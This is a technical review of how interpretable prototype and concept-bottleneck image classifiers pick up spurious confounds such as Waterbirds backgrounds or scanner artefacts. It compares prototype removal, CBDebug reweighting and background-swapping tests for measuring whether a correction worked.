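A prototype's heatmap could highlight the bird's wing in every image, even if the prototype scores another species over water slightly higher than an albatross over land. A user would have no reason to mark this prototype. Forbidding patches of open water might not help either, because the vector for a wing over water can be far from the vector for water alone, and the forgetting loss has little effect on prototypes far from the forbidden patches. Deleting the prototype would remove the useful information about the wing along with the information about water.

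### How much the surroundings matter in practice

Even when a vector depends on distant pixels, they may have little effect on it. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured this effect on CUB-200 in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each test photograph, they took the prototype with the highest similarity and drew a box around its most activated 10% of pixels. They then used an algorithm to find small changes outside the box that would reduce the similarity as much as possible.

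| Network | Average fall in similarity | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet, trained with masking | 5.0% | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| ProtoPNet, trained with masking and an alignment loss | 1.7% | 76.5% | 74.0% |

The pixels in the box never changed, so the 23.7% fall came entirely from changes to parts of the photograph that the user would consider irrelevant to that prototype. This is strong evidence that the surroundings can affect a prototype, but it doesn't show how much ordinary backgrounds affect one, because the algorithm looked for the most damaging changes.

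The other two rows show a possible remedy. In masking, the program covers random rectangles in half of the training images with grey or noise. The alignment loss penalises a prototype if its activation map changes when the network can see only the region the prototype highlights. Computing this loss lengthened training by about 40%. Masking alone achieved most of the improvement and also raised accuracy.

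This kind of training could make human feedback more reliable, since the displayed patch would show more of what the prototype responds to. But Sacha and colleagues tested it on ordinary photographs of birds and cars and did not try to remove a confound.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) found that concept predictions could depend on pixels outside the concept's region, even in datasets without shortcuts. So a prototype may also respond to pixels outside its patch, even when the training data has no obvious confounds and those pixels don't help to predict the label.

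### Confounds that no patch shows

Image compression, like scanner grain, can affect every part of an image. Schlinge and colleagues cite earlier work in which compression artefacts, the slight distortions caused by shrinking an image file, created problems for ProtoPNets. Suppose one hospital compresses its X-rays and also treats most of the severe cases. If each of ten prototypes for severe disease scores 0.2 higher on compressed images, and each has a weight of 1, the total for that class rises by 2 points. The displayed patches would all show lung tissue, and no single prototype would stand out as the one to remove.

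Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether people can use explanation methods to detect confounds in ordinary networks. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of images. When the researchers knew what to look for, some methods could reveal the tag and the stripes but worked less well for the blur.

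In a separate study, 200 people decided whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned one of two groups about possible confounds. An explanation method based on named concepts helped people notice that a network relied on a confound, but only if they had been warned and the confound was visible. None of the other explanation methods helped either group.

Prototypes might do better, because they are part of the network's calculation. But one of the failed methods showed people the training images that had most influenced a prediction, which also explains by example. The results suggest that a user who doesn't already suspect a blur or a scanner will struggle to find it by looking at patches.

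### What the predictions show after removal

The most direct evidence comes from the removal test that Enouen and Galhotra ran on PIP-Net, where worst-group accuracy stayed far below the average.

| | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, before removal | 92.3% | 71.9% | 20.4 points |
| Waterbirds, after removal | 92.6% | 74.4% | 18.2 points |
| MetaShift, before removal | 80.9% | 52.4% | 28.5 points |
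| MetaShift, after removal | 81.4% | 55.0% | 26.4 points |

Removal narrowed each gap by only about two points. Enouen and Galhotra conclude that it didn't fully eliminate the spurious correlations, and they offer two explanations for such failures. The remaining prototypes may still encode part of the confound, or the network may have relied on the confound so heavily that it never learned enough about the animals. Worst-group accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations.

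*Debugging Concept Bottlenecks through Intervention*, an earlier version of their paper, argues more generally that removing concepts is not enough if the encoder (everything that turns the image into concept scores) is incomplete or entangled. In an entangled encoder, one score reflects several features, as in the example of the wing over water.

*But that's not why* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion. It reports that revising prototypes interactively, without retraining the encoder, eliminates the effect of spurious features. Masking unwanted prototypes lowered accuracy by 1.4%, and revising them lowered it by 2.9%. However, the unchanged encoder can still mix background into a prototype that looks valid, and a small loss of accuracy doesn't rule this out.

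Removal can help when the network represents the confound separately. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) identified ten internal components associated with location but not with birds in each of several image models. Replacing each component's value with its average over the Waterbirds images raised worst-group accuracy in every model, without retraining. These components aren't prototypes, however, and birds and locations may have been easier to separate because the models had not learned the task from Waterbirds' misleading backgrounds.

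Refitting the last layer may also help. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that ordinary networks trained on Waterbirds learn to recognise the birds well even though they rely on the background when the two conflict. The network may therefore already contain the valid evidence, and refitting could give it more weight.

But refitting needs some images in which the confound and the label disagree. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses one version of Waterbirds in which every background matches the bird. It leaves last-layer retraining out of that comparison because earlier work had shown that it fails there. The auklets pose the same problem, since every one has a blue square.

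### From marked prototypes to labelled images

Besides removing the marked prototypes, Enouen and Galhotra's own method, CBDebug, uses their activations as labels to reweight the training images, pastes confounded patches into some of those images, and retrains the network.

Enouen and Galhotra report the average weights for one randomly chosen user on Waterbirds. The last column below gives the weights that would make the background independent of the bird. For example, 1,113 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds and 3,554 have land backgrounds. If the two were independent, there would be 825 waterbirds on land (1,113 × 3,554 / 4,795). There are only 56, so each would need a weight of 14.7 (825 / 56).

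| Group | Training images | CBDebug's average weight | Weight needed for independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 7.1 | 14.7 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

CBDebug had only the marks, not the true backgrounds, so it is impressive that every weight except the first moved in the right direction. Weighting lowers the share of waterbirds on water backgrounds from 95% to about 61%, and raises the share of landbirds on water backgrounds from 5% to 12%. The background still predicts the bird, which is one reason to paste patches as well.

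PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was five points higher with both steps than with removal alone, so removal had left avoidable errors. In Post-hoc CBM, worst-group accuracy rose from 25.8% to 51.9% on Waterbirds and from 84.5% to 89.3% on MetaShift.

Enouen and Galhotra also tried Learning from Failure, which reweights images using assumptions about how networks learn confounds instead of human feedback. With it, PIP-Net reached 75.4% on Waterbirds and 56.0% on MetaShift, about the same as when people removed prototypes. On Waterbirds, human feedback was clearly better only when CBDebug used it to change the training data.

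Neither ordinary retraining nor retraining with CBDebug left a network with only valid concepts. On MetaShift, users removed the concept "bookcase", which is a sign that a picture was taken indoors. Ordinary retraining replaced it with "bedroom". CBDebug avoided this, but "bird" was then among the five strongest concepts for cats.

### What carries over to other prototype networks

PIP-Net is a prototype network, so part of the evidence applies directly. A ProtoPNet could use its similarity scores as labels in the same way. The backbone would also have to train, because a frozen backbone would keep mixing the wing with the water.

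The main advantage of reweighting is that it can affect prototypes nobody marked. Suppose a user marks a bamboo prototype, and a wing prototype also encodes some bamboo. Reweighting the data makes bamboo less useful for recognising landbirds, so training is less likely to keep it in the wing prototype.

Reweighting might reduce reliance on a confound that isn't visible in any patch. If a user marks a prototype for one hospital's text label, the weights should weaken the link between that hospital and the diagnosis. The texture from that hospital's scanner would then also become less useful for predicting the diagnosis, because it occurs in the same images. Nobody seems to have tested this on a prototype network.

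The method can't help if no marked prototype responds to the confound or to something that appears with it. Reweighting also fails when the confound matches the label perfectly, because there are no exceptions to give more weight to. Pasting could still create exceptions, for example by putting the auklet's blue square on an albatross image, but only if the program pastes patches into images of other classes.

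### Feedback doesn't have to be perfect

Enouen and Galhotra give some evidence that feedback can help even when people don't find every trace of the confound. Two users marked each Post-hoc CBM network, and they agreed on only 51.4% of concepts on Waterbirds and 44.8% on MetaShift. Retraining with CBDebug still improved the average result on both datasets.

Several concepts often respond to the same images, so a user who marks "lake" but misses "harbor" has still labelled many of the pictures with water. Disabling a prototype is less robust to such a miss, because refitting can shift the disabled prototype's weight to the copy that the user missed.

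Agreement on PIP-Net was higher, at 97.9% on Waterbirds and 82.4% on MetaShift. These figures may overstate how much the users agreed, depending on how the paper calculates agreement. If two people each mark 10 of 150 prototypes and have none in common, they still agree on the 130 that both left unmarked, or 87%.

Imperfect feedback can also make results vary widely. For Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy after CBDebug had a standard deviation of 16.2 points across the six sessions. Inaccurate feedback can undermine the gains, according to the paper.

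The researchers also replaced the users with a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, which judged the named concepts. With its feedback, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% on a task of telling blond from dark hair, where gender was the confound. The network was still only about as accurate as random guessing for that group, and average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

### A test that would be sufficient

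If a confound can be cut out of an image, pasting it into images of another class tests whether it still affects the network's predictions, as with the auklet's square pasted onto an albatross. Adebayo and colleagues define a suitable measure, the spurious score. They take images that lack the confound and that the network doesn't assign to the confounded class, add the confound, and count how many the network now assigns to that class.

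They treated a network as reliant on the confound if the score was above 0.85 and as normal if it was below 0.1. For medical use, 0.1 is a generous limit, because a skin-lesion network could pass even if a coloured patch made it classify as benign 9% of the melanomas it had recognised without the patch. As in the pasting test for birds, the experimenter should also report the change in the class score.

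The test also needs enough images. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) created the missing group in the skin collection by adding coloured patches to 60 malignant images for validation and 479 for testing. If a tenth of the predictions changed, the 95% margin of error would be about 8 percentage points with 60 images and 3 with 479.

Backgrounds take more work because someone has to separate them from the object first. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) used 287 hand-labelled masks to train a detector that did this for the whole Waterbirds training set, so the effort is manageable.

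Swapped backgrounds could also reveal prototypes that look valid but encode their surroundings. The experimenter would keep the bird's pixels fixed, replace everything else, and record how each remaining prototype's similarity score changes. If the wing prototype scores 4.6 over water and 2.4 over land, it encodes the water, even if its patch shows only a wing. This would adapt Sacha and colleagues' test to use changes relevant to a particular confound.

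Next, the experimenter should report accuracy for every combination of label and confound, and compare the lowest with that of a network trained on data without the confound. Average accuracy is not enough, as PIP-Net's 92.6% on Waterbirds shows.

The images used to choose training settings can also affect whether a confound survives. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared validation sets in which a shortcut was balanced across the classes with sets in which it stayed linked to the label. Signs of shortcut learning were much stronger with the linked sets, because the validation results did not penalize use of the shortcut. A correction tuned on such images could bring the confound back. The balanced images used for tuning should also be different from those used in the final test.

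An experimenter can't cleanly cut a diffuse confound, such as a scanner's texture, out of one image and paste it into another, so testing for it requires data from a new source. The experimenter should test the network before and after the correction on the same new images. Because the equipment and labelling habits are then the same for both versions, a difference in their results is easier to attribute to the correction. The invented figures below show two possible outcomes.

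| Network | Original hospital | New hospital | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| After a successful correction | 87% | 82% | 5 points |
| After a failed correction | 89% | 69% | 20 points |

When researchers have no second source of data, they can sometimes divide the data they have. Schlinge and colleagues split animal photographs by colour so that the training and test images showed different environments. The same idea would work for scanners if the image files record which machine took each picture. As with the COVID-19 X-rays, positive and negative cases should come from the same machines.
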